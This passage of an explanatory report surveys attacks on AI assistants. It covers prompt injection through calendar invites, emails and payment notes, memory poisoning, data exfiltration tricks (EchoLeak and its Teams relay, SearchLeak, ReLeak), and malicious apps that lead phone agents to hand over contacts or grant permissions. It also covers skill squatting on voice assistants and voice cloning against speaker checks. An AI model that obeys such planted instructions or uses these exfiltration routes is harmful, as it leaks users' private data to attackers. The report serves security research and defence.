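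The researchers argued that an attacker could substitute a phishing link, and that people would be more likely to trust it from Google's assistant than from a stranger's email. A later test supports this. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe sending a customer of the online bank Bunq €0.02 with instructions for the bank's assistant in the payment description. When the customer asked the assistant about recent transactions, it delivered a personalised phishing attack.

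In long-term memory poisoning, the injection makes the assistant save a false fact or a standing instruction, which it then uses in future chats. For this class, the study relies on Rehberger's demonstration in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*. He uploaded a document about Einstein and asked for a summary. Hidden instructions made Gemini end the summary by asking whether he wanted to learn more. If he replied "yes", "sure" or "no", Gemini saved new information about him, including that he was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat. It then used the false age when answering a new question.

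Gemini shows a notice with a link when it saves a memory, so an attentive user could catch this. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low. Those ratings may be fair for a false age, but a standing instruction to favour one investment could influence many later answers, long after the user has forgotten the document.

In tool misuse, the attacker exploits the same agent that fetched the malicious text. For example, the user asked for the week's events, and the calendar agent later deleted one of them at random. In automatic agent invocation, the attacker brings in a different agent. Examples include the window attack and two others in which the researchers switched on a boiler and the lights.

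The last class, automatic app invocation, moves the attack from the assistant to other apps on the phone. It worked only on Android.

### Getting into other apps through links

Gemini's Utilities agent can open links on an Android phone. The phone may pass a link to an installed app, which then acts with its own permissions. An attacker can therefore use the camera through a video-call app even if the assistant has no camera tool.

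The researchers demonstrated this with Zoom. They put instructions in the title of an invitation, along with the link to a meeting they controlled. When the user thanked Gemini, the phone opened Zoom, joined the meeting and streamed the user's video. The attack also worked when they put the instructions in the subject line of an email.

When an ordinary web link opened, the phone's browser contacted the attacker's server and revealed the phone's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. The researchers used this address to estimate the user's location. IP addresses usually give only a rough position, and the researchers scored this case as revealing a neighbourhood or town. A link could also start a file download.

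To steal calendar data, the researchers sent two invitations. The first made Gemini write a web address that included the titles of the user's events, and the second made it open that address when the user said "thanks". The server at that address received the titles of six meetings. In the email version, it received the subject line of one message. The study calls this the exfiltration of a user's emails, a broad term for what the test captured, although a subject line can be valuable if it contains a login code.

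Nassi and colleagues also describe a worm that would steal the victim's contacts and email the same instructions to each of them. They argue that it would work but report no test. The paper describes 11 attacks that the researchers carried out themselves, not counting the worm, phishing and Rehberger's memory attack. They expected further variants that would place instructions in a notification the phone summarises automatically, or in the name of a restaurant listed on Google Maps.

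### How the study scored the risk

The scoring method adapts ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. It rates each attack's likelihood and impact, then combines the two ratings using a matrix.

Likelihood is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks:

likelihood = (equipment + expertise + opportunity + knowledge + preparation time + user interaction) / 6

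Impact has four categories: financial, operational, safety and privacy. The researchers rate each from negligible to critical and use only the highest.

| Likelihood | Negligible impact | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely (2.4 to 3) | Low | Medium | High | Very high | Critical |
| Likely (1.8 to below 2.4) | Low | Medium | High | High | Very high |
| Moderately likely (1.2 to below 1.8) | Very low | Low | Medium | High | High |
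| Unlikely (0.6 to below 1.2) | Very low | Very low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Very unlikely (below 0.6) | Very low | Very low | Very low | Low | Low |

Take the window attack. It needs only a laptop (3) and the skills of a computing graduate (2). The attacker can strike at any time (3), must know the victim's email address (2) and can prepare in less than a day (3). The victim has to do something, but it is something people do often, such as asking about their events (2). The likelihood is therefore:

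(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 15 / 6 = 2.5

An attack that opens a resident's window counts as "very likely". The researchers rated its financial impact negligible and its operational impact minor, since the resident can close the window. They rated the safety impact severe because a burglar could climb in, and the privacy impact critical because someone could photograph the resident. The overall risk is critical because it follows the highest impact rating.

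The paper's ratings are judgements, and small changes to them can alter the result. If the loss of privacy had been rated as severe, the window attack would have come out as very high. "Very likely" is also misleading, because the six factors measure how easy an attack is, not how many people want to carry it out or how often it succeeds.

The researchers then rescored the attacks on the assumption that the assistant had a set of defences they recommend, such as keeping agents' contexts separate and asking the user before an action that relies on outside data. They judged that an attacker would now need a cluster of graphics processors (1), doctoral-level expertise in AI (1), detailed knowledge of the defences (0) and months of preparation (0). Opportunity and user interaction would stay the same:

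(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 = 7 / 6 ≈ 1.17

With a likelihood of "unlikely", the window attack drops from critical to medium.

| Attack | Original rating | With the recommended defences |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming video, opening windows, stealing emails, worm | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing meeting details | Very high | Medium |
| Phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Abusive speech, switching on the boiler or lights, finding the user's location | High | Low |
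| Spam, deleting events, downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of the threats posed a high to critical risk, but their list has ten such threats out of 14, or 71%. Counting the Zoom attacks by invitation and by email as separate threats would give 73%.

The lower ratings are a forecast, because the researchers didn't repeat their attacks against the defences. The window attack's score of 1.17 is also only just below the high-risk threshold of 1.2. If preparation took a few weeks instead of months, the score would be 8/6, or about 1.33, and the attack would still be a high risk.

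Google received the findings on 22 February 2025 and later told the researchers that it had added several layers of defence, including more confirmations, stricter handling of links and software that detects injections. It reran the original attacks and many variations in internal tests. In a statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had sent it videos of them.

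The researchers ran all the tests on their own Gemini accounts, and the paper doesn't report how many attempts each attack took. The study therefore shows that these attacks were possible against real products in early 2025, but not how reliably they would have worked on other people.

### How stolen data gets out

An attacker who can make an assistant find private data still needs a way to receive it. The usual method is to put the data in a web address, because a server can record every address requested from it.

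A link in the assistant's reply can leak private data if the user clicks it. An image can do so without a click, because a browser or chat window contacts the image's address to display it. The assistant may also have tools, such as email, that can send the data directly.

EchoLeak, the 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how many safeguards an attacker may have to get past. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is an account from the team that discovered the flaw. Copilot answers questions by searching the user's mailbox, files and chats for relevant passages.

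Microsoft used a classifier to detect injections in incoming text. The researchers evaded it by wording the email's instructions as if they were for the human recipient, without mentioning AI. They also needed Copilot to select the email when the user asked about something else, so they made it long, with sections disguised as guides to staff induction, leave and other office topics, and repeated the instructions in each one. A question on any of these topics could then bring up the email.

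The instructions made Copilot pick out the most sensitive information in its context and add it to a web address. Copilot normally removed outside links from its replies, but it missed links written in a less common format, which also worked for images. Microsoft's page loaded images only from sites on an approved list, but the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it received. The browser therefore contacted Teams, which passed the data to the attacker's server. Another instruction kept Copilot from citing the email as a source.

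"Zero-click" means that the user didn't have to open the email or click on anything. They did have to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email, which regular users would probably do sooner or later.

Researchers reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May, and both sides made it public on 11 June, according to the timeline in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026).

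The same paper describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that worked when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email made the agent look for sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The request came from the service's computers, so it might leave no trace in the user's browser or the employer's device monitoring. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in controlled tests.

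### New attacks in 2026

In January 2026, less than a year after Nassi and colleagues reported their attacks to Google, the security company Miggo disclosed another attack that used a calendar invitation. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) explains that the instructions were in the event's description, which Gemini reads when it answers questions about the user's schedule. According to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*, the instructions made Gemini summarise the user's private meetings and write the summaries into a new calendar event, which leaked them to the attacker. The attack needed no web address because the data left through the calendar.

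Google has since blocked this attack too. But Miggo used a simple instruction in ordinary language, which suggests that the forecast that such attacks would require doctoral expertise and months of preparation was too optimistic, at least for the defences Google had. Gavish (2026), writing for Google's AI security team in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that indirect prompt injection has no one-time solution.

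Varonis' *SearchLeak* (June 2026) described a similar attack on Microsoft's Copilot, which started with a link to a genuine Microsoft site. The link contained a search request, which Copilot treated as instructions as soon as the user clicked. Copilot searched the user's mailbox and put the title of an email into an image's address. Microsoft had a filter that made such images harmless, but it ran only after Copilot had finished its reply. The browser displayed the reply as it arrived, so it had already requested the image. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was on the approved list and relayed the request, just as Teams had in EchoLeak.

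The Next Web reported that Microsoft fixed the flaw and rated it critical, although it scored a medium 6.5 on the standard severity scale. In another 2026 attack on Copilot, Rehberger used fonts, which a browser also downloads automatically. According to Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, Copilot found this method when he used it to help with the attack.

On 3 December, the team behind EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs, published three more zero-click attacks on Copilot, which it named ReLeak. Each began with an email that the victim didn't need to open. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the data left through an image address, a link in a saved file, or code that Copilot ran. Microsoft had documented that the environment for running code blocked outgoing traffic, but the block failed. Microsoft fixed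 the three flaws between 17 September and 15 November. The researchers said that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak, as quoted in Faisal's *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (2026).

Other companies have had the same problem. In August, SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reported that a web page could make the assistant Grok leak users' chats, and that the attack still worked two months after Grok's developer learned of it.

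Many of the Copilot attacks wouldn't work directly on a smart speaker without a screen, because it has no images or fonts to load. A phone assistant gives an attacker more options because it can display its replies, open links and send messages. As long as the model keeps following instructions in the text it reads, blocking one way of sending data out helps only until someone finds another.

### Attacks on real victims

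Security researchers carried out all the attacks above in controlled tests, and none of the reports identifies a real victim. Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak had affected no customers, and Cato knows of no criminal use of ReLeak. News coverage can suggest otherwise. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described ReLeak as a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims", but the "hackers" were the researchers who reported the flaws.

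The lack of known victims is only weak evidence that there are none. A successful EchoLeak attack would have looked to the user like a broken image, and ShadowLeak could leave no trace on the user's device. In cases like these, the company that runs the assistant is best placed to find evidence of an attack.

Evidence is better for public web pages, because researchers can search them. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search of an archive that collects two to three billion pages a month. Google looked for phrases typical of injections, had Gemini judge whether each match was a real injection, and checked the results by hand. Most of the injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or efforts to guide or turn away AI systems. A few were meant to steal data or delete files, but they were crude and looked like experiments. Google found no significant use of the data-theft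 methods that researchers had published in 2025. However, the number of malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages. Most came from a few templates that many sites reused. About 70% were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, such as comments in the code. The researchers also ran 5,200 experiments to test whether 13 models would follow injections like these. The models did so at most 8% of the time, and the highest rates came from smaller models that received the page as plain text.

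That figure doesn't apply to an invitation written for one particular assistant and tested beforehand. A search of public pages also can't find injections in private mailboxes and calendars, which are the main route to a personal assistant. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing injection tools to target AI agents.

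## Malicious apps that obtain data through the assistant

An attacker can publish software that the assistant works with, instead of sending the assistant text from outside. Researchers first studied this with voice skills for Alexa and Google Assistant, which could trick people into giving private information to the wrong company. More recently, they have studied phone apps, which can get an assistant to collect private data without the user saying any of it.

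### Skills with confusable names

People usually choose a phone app from a store page that shows its developer and customer reviews. A voice skill can bypass that page because Alexa automatically enables a skill when a customer asks for it by name, as *SkillFence* (2022) explains. A request to open "Fitbit" could therefore start a malicious skill called "Phitbit" that the customer has never seen listed.

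*Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa* (Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues, 2018) measured how predictable Alexa's mishearings were. The researchers submitted recordings of 60 Americans saying 188 words, each recording 50 times, and Alexa transcribed 69% correctly. Many of the errors varied from one attempt to the next, but Alexa misheard 24 of the words more than half the time, mostly as the same wrong word. For example, it heard "coal" as "call". An attacker can register the wrong word as the name of a skill and wait for people to ask for the right one. The researchers named this skill squatting, after the practice of registering misspelt web addresses.

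To test it, they used half of the speakers to find 27 confusable pairs of names, then played Alexa recordings of the other half. The wrong skill opened at least once for 25 of the pairs. Alexa opened "call" for every request for "coal" and "Maine" for 3% of the requests for "main", but it never opened "Boyle" for "boil". Some mishearings were much more common for speakers of one gender or from one region, so an attacker could choose a name that mainly affected, for example, people from New England.

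Kumar and colleagues ran these tests in Amazon's developer environment, where no customer could open the skills by accident. But they found 381 pairs of confusable names already in the public store. One reviewer complained that "Phish Geek", a skill about the rock band Phish, told them about fish.

*Dangerous Skills* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2019) described a variant that works even when Alexa recognizes every word correctly. If several skills could match a request, Alexa opened the one with the longest matching name. A skill called "sleep sounds please" would therefore open whenever a user asked for "sleep sounds" and added "please". Half of the Echo owners in the researchers' survey used "please" in at least one of their example commands. On Alexa, adding "please" to the name captured the request for all ten skills the researchers tried. On Google Assistant, the attack worked only after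 they changed the spelling to "plese".

The researchers also published four imitations of a popular sleep-sounds skill and a control skill whose name resembled no other. All five played harmless sounds. Over three weeks, 325 people opened "sleep sounds please" and 200 opened the control. Two of the other imitations attracted fewer people than the control, so these counts are weak evidence. Users' behavior is better evidence, because users of the imitations quit without playing anything four to eight times as often as users of the control, and some asked for sounds that only the popular skill offered.

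Zhang and colleagues then compared the pronunciation of 19,670 skill names in Amazon's store. They found 4,718 skills with a name that sounded identical or very similar to another's. Many were probably innocent, since 66 skills were called "cat facts". The name "me a dog fact" seems less innocent, because it makes sense only as a way to catch people who say "tell me a dog fact".

### Skills that pretend to close

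A skill that is already open can impersonate the assistant or another skill, which Zhang and colleagues call masquerading. When a user said "stop", Alexa passed the word to the skill and relied on the skill to end the session. A malicious skill could reply "Goodbye", play a silent audio file and keep listening. Saying "exit" forced the skill to close, but only 14% of the Alexa users surveyed had ever said it, while 91% had said "stop". Silent audio files could keep a skill open for about three minutes on Alexa and six on Google Assistant, or longer if anyone in the room spoke.

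A skill could also pretend to hand the user over to another skill. About a quarter of the people surveyed had tried to open a skill while still talking to another, which neither assistant allowed. A malicious skill could act as if the switch had worked and then ask for the information the other skill would normally need. Google Assistant announced each new skill with a set phrase and a sound, but the researchers recorded both and played them back, and the participants in their study didn't notice. Real customers created such opportunities too, since 52 of the 9,582 requests to the published sleep-sounds skills were attempts to open something else and 485 were attempts to quit.

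*Smart Spies* (2019), by the security company SRLabs, demonstrated working versions of these attacks on both companies' speakers. SRLabs first submitted harmless skills, then changed them after they passed review. One skill gave a fake error message so that the user would think it had failed to start. After a long silence, it announced a security update and asked for the user's password. Another said goodbye but kept listening. On a Google Home, it could keep sending its developer transcripts of everything the device recognised until nobody had spoken for about 30 seconds.

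Zhang and colleagues had told Amazon and Google about masquerading in February 2018. Three months later, the only protection they knew of at Amazon was a check for empty recordings. SRLabs instead created its silences by giving the speaker text it couldn't pronounce. Its attacks were still possible when SRLabs retested them in December 2019, after making them public. Amazon reportedly fixed the problem of long silences in 2022, after Esposito and colleagues' attack on the Echo.

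### What store review let through

Amazon and Google review each skill before publishing it. Cheng, Wilson and colleagues, in *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (2020), tested this process by submitting skills that deliberately broke the stores' rules on content and privacy. Over 15 months, Amazon approved all 234 of them. Google approved 148 of 381 (39%). To warn any human reviewer, some of the worst skills announced before the offensive part that they contained rule-breaking content for testing. After each approval, the researchers removed the offending content before customers could encounter it.

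They also checked other developers' skills for children. On Alexa, 31 of 755 broke the rules, as did one of the 114 on Google.

Better reviewers could have caught many malicious skills, but review is limited because a skill runs on its developer's server, where the store can't inspect the code. Reviewers can only test a skill by talking to it, and the developer can change its answers after approval without another review. The store page doesn't reliably identify the developer either. *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (Lentzsch et al., 2021) analysed 90,194 skills from seven Alexa stores and found that an attacker could publish under any company's name.

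Amazon told Cheng and colleagues that it had added more checks to its certification process. Google removed a rule-breaking skill they had reported, fixed a related flaw and paid them a reward.

It is unclear how much real harm resulted. In *"Are you home alone?" "Yes"* (2020), researchers also altered their own Alexa skills after approval and escaped detection for a long time. They searched the store for other skills that exploited the same weaknesses and found none, but noted that a skill that misbehaves only briefly would be easy to miss. The trade publication Voicebot argued in *Researchers Snuck 234 Policy-Flouting Alexa Skills Past Amazon* that the threat might be overblown, since Amazon also checks skills after publication and is more likely to catch a malicious one if it draws bad reviews or complaints.

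### A refund request that leads to the address book

A malicious skill mostly depends on what people can be persuaded to say aloud. A phone assistant that can open apps and read their screens can expose much more to a malicious developer, including data the user has never mentioned. Some attacks on phones target the assistant directly, for example by exploiting a flaw in Siri that let an app speak as the user, or by tampering with what an agent reads from the screen. *Who Asked for My Data?*, published in November 2026, examines a simpler method, in which the app asks for the data.

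Suppose a user tells an agent to check the status of a refund in a malicious shopping app. The refund page displays a notice that the app must verify a contact before showing the status, with directions for doing so. The app withholds the status until the agent complies, and shows the notice again if the agent tries to skip the step. The rest of the app can work normally.

The researchers describe three patterns for such an attack. In the first, the agent retypes data it has seen. It opens Contacts, reads the first contact's phone number, returns to the shopping app and enters the number in a form. The app can obtain only what appears on the screen, but the agent may visit several screens. When the researchers tried this with the payment app Alipay, their malicious app received the merchant, amount, time and reference number of a transaction, none of which was related to the user's request.

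In the second pattern, the agent uses the phone's sharing function. It opens the contact, taps "Share" and selects the shopping app, and the phone sends the app the contact's name and number. This can reveal more than the agent has read. When the researchers had an agent share a travel note from Google Keep, the malicious app received the travel dates, a home address, and someone's name and phone number.

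In the third, the agent grants the app a permission. The refund page asks for access to contacts, the phone shows its usual dialog, and the agent taps "Allow". The app can now read the entire address book by itself for as long as the permission lasts, even long after the user has forgotten about the refund.

### Why the sandbox and permissions don't help

The attack never breaches the sandbox. In the first two patterns, the shopping app never tries to open another app's files, and the sandbox does not restrict what the agent passes between apps.

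The permission system also works as designed. It blocks the shopping app from reading contacts until someone taps "Allow". The dialog is meant to let the phone's owner decide, but the system treats the agent's tap as the owner's decision.

Narrower permissions don't solve this by themselves. Android and iOS can limit an app to particular photos or files that the user selects, which protects the rest. But if the agent selects them, a malicious app can tell it which ones to pick. In the experiments, malicious apps obtained this kind of access about as easily as permission for a whole category of data.

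### How often the agents complied

The researchers built a testing system called MobiBound. They started from the official documentation for Android, iOS and HarmonyOS (Huawei's operating system) and selected 11 categories of private data, such as contacts, calendars, photos, location and health records. They tested two of these, text messages and call logs, only on Android. They combined the categories with the three patterns and each system's protections to produce 83 scenarios: 34 on Android, 28 on iOS and 21 on HarmonyOS.

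In each scenario, the user made an ordinary request, such as checking the status of an order, and the malicious app demanded data that the user hadn't mentioned. The researchers had placed known data on the phone. They counted an attack as successful only if the malicious app received that data, whether or not the agent then finished the user's task.

They tested nine agents on Android, seven of which also ran on iOS and four on HarmonyOS. Each agent used five different language models in turn and attempted every scenario five times with each model:

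(34 × 9 + 28 × 7 + 21 × 4) × 5 × 5 = 14,650 trials

The malicious app obtained the data in 13,835 trials, or 94.44%. The three patterns worked about equally well, at 95% for retyping, 94% for sharing and 95% for permissions. The operating system also made little difference, with success rates of 94% on Android and iOS and 96% on HarmonyOS. Only the choice of model mattered much. The app succeeded in 82% of trials with Gemini 3.7 Flash and in 96% to 99% with the other four models.

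The agent refused, cancelled or denied the request in only 357 of the 815 unsuccessful trials, or 2.4% of all trials. In the other 458, it got stuck or ran out of steps, often after it had begun to follow the app's directions.

The researchers also repeated 391 successful attacks with parts of the malicious app removed. When the app displayed the demand but no longer withheld the result, 52% of the attacks still succeeded, even though the agent could have continued without handing over the data. When the app withheld the result but gave no directions, fewer than 2% succeeded. The attack worked 94% of the time when the app displayed the demand as a picture, which a text-only filter would miss.

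### What the 94% applies to

All nine agents were public projects on GitHub. They included Mobile-Agent-v3 and other research systems, Open-AutoGLM from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Arbigent, which developers use to test apps. None was an assistant that a phone maker supplies, such as Siri or Gemini. The iOS tests ran iOS 27.0 on an iPhone 11, which is too old to run Siri AI. The paper doesn't explain how the agents operated that phone, although iOS doesn't normally let one installed app control another.

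A phone maker's assistant could have restrictions that these agents lacked. On Android, for instance, an assistant whose screen-operation session covers only the shopping app might be unable to open Contacts. *Who Asked for My Data?* doesn't test such restrictions. The researchers also included only scenarios in which they had found a workable route to the data. The 94% therefore measures how readily these agents complied with a well-designed demand, and is weak evidence of what share of the private data on a phone is exposed.

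Some of the models were also fairly old or small. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, dates from October 2025. Newer models might be more suspicious, but nothing in the results suggests that general ability is enough to make a model suspicious. The agents had to be quite capable to carry out the attack, which involved finding data in one app and delivering it to another.

### Eight added defences

The researchers then tried eight ways to stop the attack. Five of them try to improve the agent's decisions:

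- **A warning in the user's request** tells the agent to use only the current app's data and permissions, and not to take personal data from other apps.
- **A warning in the standing instructions** explains general security principles, such as sharing no more than the task requires.
- **Both warnings** can be combined.
- **Task Alignment** checks whether each operation is consistent with the user's task.
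- **Task Scope** checks whether data transfers and new permissions are within the limits of the task, and blocks those that aren't.

The researchers tested these with one agent, Open-AutoGLM, and all five models. Each figure in the table is the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Defence | Retyping | Sharing | Permission | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 93% | 95% | 94% |
| Warning in the user's request | 76% | 73% | 15% | 50% |
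| Warning in the standing instructions | 92% | 94% | 94% | 93% |
| Both warnings | 67% | 72% | 20% | 49% |
| Task Alignment | 95% | 93% | 44% | 73% |
| Task Scope | 80% | 81% | 44% | 66% |

General principles made almost no difference. The warning in the user's request worked much better, mostly because it stopped agents from granting permissions. Agents can easily recognise a permission dialog as something the user has forbidden, whereas reading pages and filling in forms are routine tasks for them.

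The effect of that warning also varied widely between models. It reduced the attacks' success rate to 18% with Gemini 3.7 Flash, but only to 67% with GPT-5.6 Luna. Adding the general principles to the warning improved the result for GPT-5.6 Luna and made it worse for Claude Haiku 4.5. Each figure comes from only 83 trials, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Even the best of these defences would be awkward in practice. The user would have to attach the warning to every request, and the warning would also prohibit some of the most useful things an assistant can do, such as copying a friend's address from a message into a taxi app. The paper doesn't report how often any of the defences would block legitimate requests.

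The other three defences hide the contents of an app from the agent. An agent sees a screen mainly by taking a screenshot or by reading the description of buttons and text that the phone provides for accessibility tools such as screen readers. The researchers tried blocking screenshots, restricting access to the description, and doing both. They could do this only in apps they had built. They left out the permission pattern because it doesn't depend on what the agent can see in another app. They ran these tests on all nine agents, using GPT-5.6 Luna.

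Without protection, the attacks succeeded 98.5% of the time. Blocking screenshots reduced this to 54%. Restricting the description had no effect, and adding it to screenshot blocking did not lower the rate further. With screenshots blocked, no attacks succeeded on HarmonyOS and 44% did on Android, but the rate on iOS stayed at 97%. The iOS protection reacts to screen recording and mirroring but generally doesn't prevent single screenshots.

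Hiding the screen completely would protect a bank balance from this attack, but it would also stop the assistant from telling the user what the balance is. An app's developer has to decide in advance whether to hide the screen, without knowing which request the assistant is working on.

### Scanners found nothing

None of the four security scanners the researchers tried flagged any of their 83 test apps as malicious. They submitted all the apps to VirusTotal, VirSCAN and Hybrid Analysis, but only the Android and iOS ones to MobSF, which couldn't process the HarmonyOS format.

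Scanners usually examine an app's code or run the app and watch what it does. *Mobile App Analysis in the New Era* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists agent-driven interactions among the developments that create blind spots for these methods. When a malicious app obtains data through an assistant, a separate agent moves the data. The app itself contains only a form, a permission request or a way to receive shared files, which thousands of honest apps also have.

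The researchers didn't submit the apps to Apple's or Google's store, so they didn't test whether the apps would pass review. A reviewer who noticed a demand for a stranger's phone number on a refund page might well reject the app. But many phone apps load their text from a server, so a developer could add the demand after approval, much as SRLabs changed its skills.

### How this differs from prompt injection

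The refund page fits a broad definition of indirect prompt injection. The researchers treat injection as one possible way to trigger the data transfer and focus on what the malicious app can obtain as a result. Preventing injection requires somewhat different defences from limiting what the app can obtain.

A model could learn to be suspicious of the calendar attack on Gemini, because listing meetings doesn't require opening a window. The refund attack would be harder to recognize, because the user has chosen the app and asked for something only it can provide, and the demand appears where a genuine one would. Legitimate apps often require verification, such as a code just sent by text message, so an agent that ignored all such demands would fail at many ordinary tasks.

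So a model trained to ignore stray commands may still follow this one, because it looks like the next step of the task. The Task Alignment result supports this, since the check prevented about half of the attacks that relied on a new permission but none of those in which the agent retyped or shared the data. By the check's criterion, filling in the form served the user's goal of seeing the refund status.

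The user might still object to giving the app a friend's phone number in exchange for that status, and the agent can't tell from the original request. The researchers recommend that an agent stop when an app requires it to disclose information before continuing, and explain the requirement to the user on a confirmation screen that the agent can't answer itself.

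## Checking who is speaking and whether the device is unlocked

Some attackers can misuse an assistant just by speaking to it, without a hidden instruction or an app. A flatmate can ask the kitchen speaker for someone else's appointments, and a thief can ask a locked phone to send a message. To limit this, companies use speaker recognition, which compares the voice with the owner's, and the lock screen, which requires a PIN, fingerprint or face before riskier actions.

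### How a device recognises a voice

Speech recognition works out the words, while speaker recognition works out who said them. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From One Stolen Utterance*, describe how open-source systems do it:

1. The owner enrols by recording a sample, typically about 30 seconds of speech. An Amazon Echo asks for several set sentences.
2. A neural network converts the sample into a voice embedding, a list of numbers that describes how the voice sounds. The system stores this list.
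3. When someone speaks later, the system computes a new embedding and compares it with the stored one. It accepts the speaker if the similarity reaches a set threshold.

The usual measure is cosine similarity. For a stored embedding a and a new one b:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Two recordings of the same person typically get a similarity score between 0.6 and 0.8, out of a maximum of 1, according to *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Apple, Amazon and Google don't publish their algorithms, so their assistants may differ in the details.

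The threshold affects two error rates. The false acceptance rate is the share of other people's attempts that the system accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of the owner's attempts that it rejects. A higher threshold keeps out more of the other people but also rejects the owner more often, for example when they have a cold. Researchers often summarise a system by its equal error rate, which is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal.

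A system that rarely accepts human impostors can still accept cloned voices. Hong and colleagues set their system's threshold to accept only 0.01% of impostor attempts. They trained three freely available voice-cloning programs on 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers. The system accepted 43%, 56% and 83% of the three programs' cloned speech. The clones' average similarity to the real speaker was between 0.56 and 0.68, so a threshold high enough to reject most of them would often reject the owner too. Hong and colleagues say in their abstract that cloning defeats commercial systems, but they used a single research model in this experiment.

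### What the companies promise

With Google's version, Voice Match, a device gives no personal results to a voice it doesn't recognise, according to Google's help page. But Google also warns that a similar voice might be able to send an email or view the calendar. If the owner allows personal results and nobody has set up Voice Match, anyone can get them. Google once let people unlock Android phones by voice, warning that a similar voice or a recording might work too. It later removed the feature, as Android Authority reported.

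Amazon makes a stronger claim in *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*, which says voice recognition "ensures that only recognized household members place orders", although *What Is Alexa Voice ID?* presents it mainly as a way to personalise music, calendars and messages. The purchase restriction doesn't cover Amazon Pay transactions or digital purchases such as Kindle books. Customers can also require a four-digit voice code for purchases, although anyone in the room may overhear it.

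As a second check on some requests, Apple's HomePod speaker sends a notification to the owner's iPhone and waits for the owner to authenticate there, according to Apple's *Set up voice recognition on HomePod or HomePod mini*. The owner also gets a notification after the HomePod fulfils a personal request, unless they have turned this off.

### Recorded and cloned voices

Wang and colleagues tested whether a cloned voice could pass as the owner's on a fifth-generation Echo Dot. They enrolled 18 volunteers, cloned each voice from one recording of less than 15 seconds, and played the clones from a metre away. With the cloning program XTTS, the Echo identified the clone as the owner and revealed private information every time, and it completed a purchase in 83% of attempts. With another program, VALL-E X, the rates were 78% for identification, 56% for private information and 39% for purchases.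 Amazon acknowledged the vulnerability.

An attacker who fails can often try again. The researchers also attacked a bank's app, which allowed only a few failed attempts. Clones made with XTTS passed its voice check 45% of the time, but three attempts were enough to get past the check for 69% of the victims. (The bank also had other security checks, which the researchers didn't try to defeat.)

In *Analysis of the security and privacy of smart personal assistants*, Palacios-Castrillo, Palacios and colleagues (2026) compared three smart speakers in a quiet living room. They first used each device without registering a voice. The Alexa device made a purchase without any verification, and the Google device revealed personal information about the user's contacts. The HomePod refused all sensitive requests.

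The researchers registered an owner's voice on all three devices and found that each checked the speaker's voice only during the wake phrase. Once the owner had said "Alexa" or "Hey Google", anyone could speak the rest of the command. An attacker therefore needs a clone of the owner's voice for only a word or two. The table shows whether each device accepted the wake phrase as the owner's.

| Who or what says the wake phrase | HomePod mini | Echo Show 5 | Google Home Mini |
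|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | No | No | No |
| Recording of the owner | Only when sped up | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary text-to-speech | No | No | No |
| Clone made with SV2TTS | No | Yes | No |
| Clone made with PlayHT | No | Yes | Yes |
| Clone made with XTTS | No | Yes | Yes |
| Clone made with Resemble.AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The HomePod ignored a recording at normal speed but accepted it at 1.2 or 1.5 times the speed. Palacios-Castrillo and colleagues suspect the HomePod checks for high frequencies, which recording and playback tend to weaken. They had to switch off the owner's other Apple devices to test the HomePod's voice check alone. In normal use, many of its sensitive functions also require the owner's iPhone to be nearby, so an attacker with a successful voice clone may achieve little.

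Alexa also had a simpler weakness. When a stranger asked "who am I?", it gave the account holder's name and offered to learn the stranger's voice. After the stranger enrolled, Alexa accepted their commands.

These tests cover only a few voices and some fairly old software (the HomePod ran version 16.6, from 2023). They don't show how the newer Alexa+ behaves, but if it still checks only the wake word, its longer conversations would give other people more time to speak after the check.

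### Can a device recognise a loudspeaker?

Recorded and cloned voices both reach the device through a loudspeaker, so a liveness check that reliably detected loudspeakers would stop both, however good the imitation. Other detectors look for traces that speech-generating software leaves in the sound.

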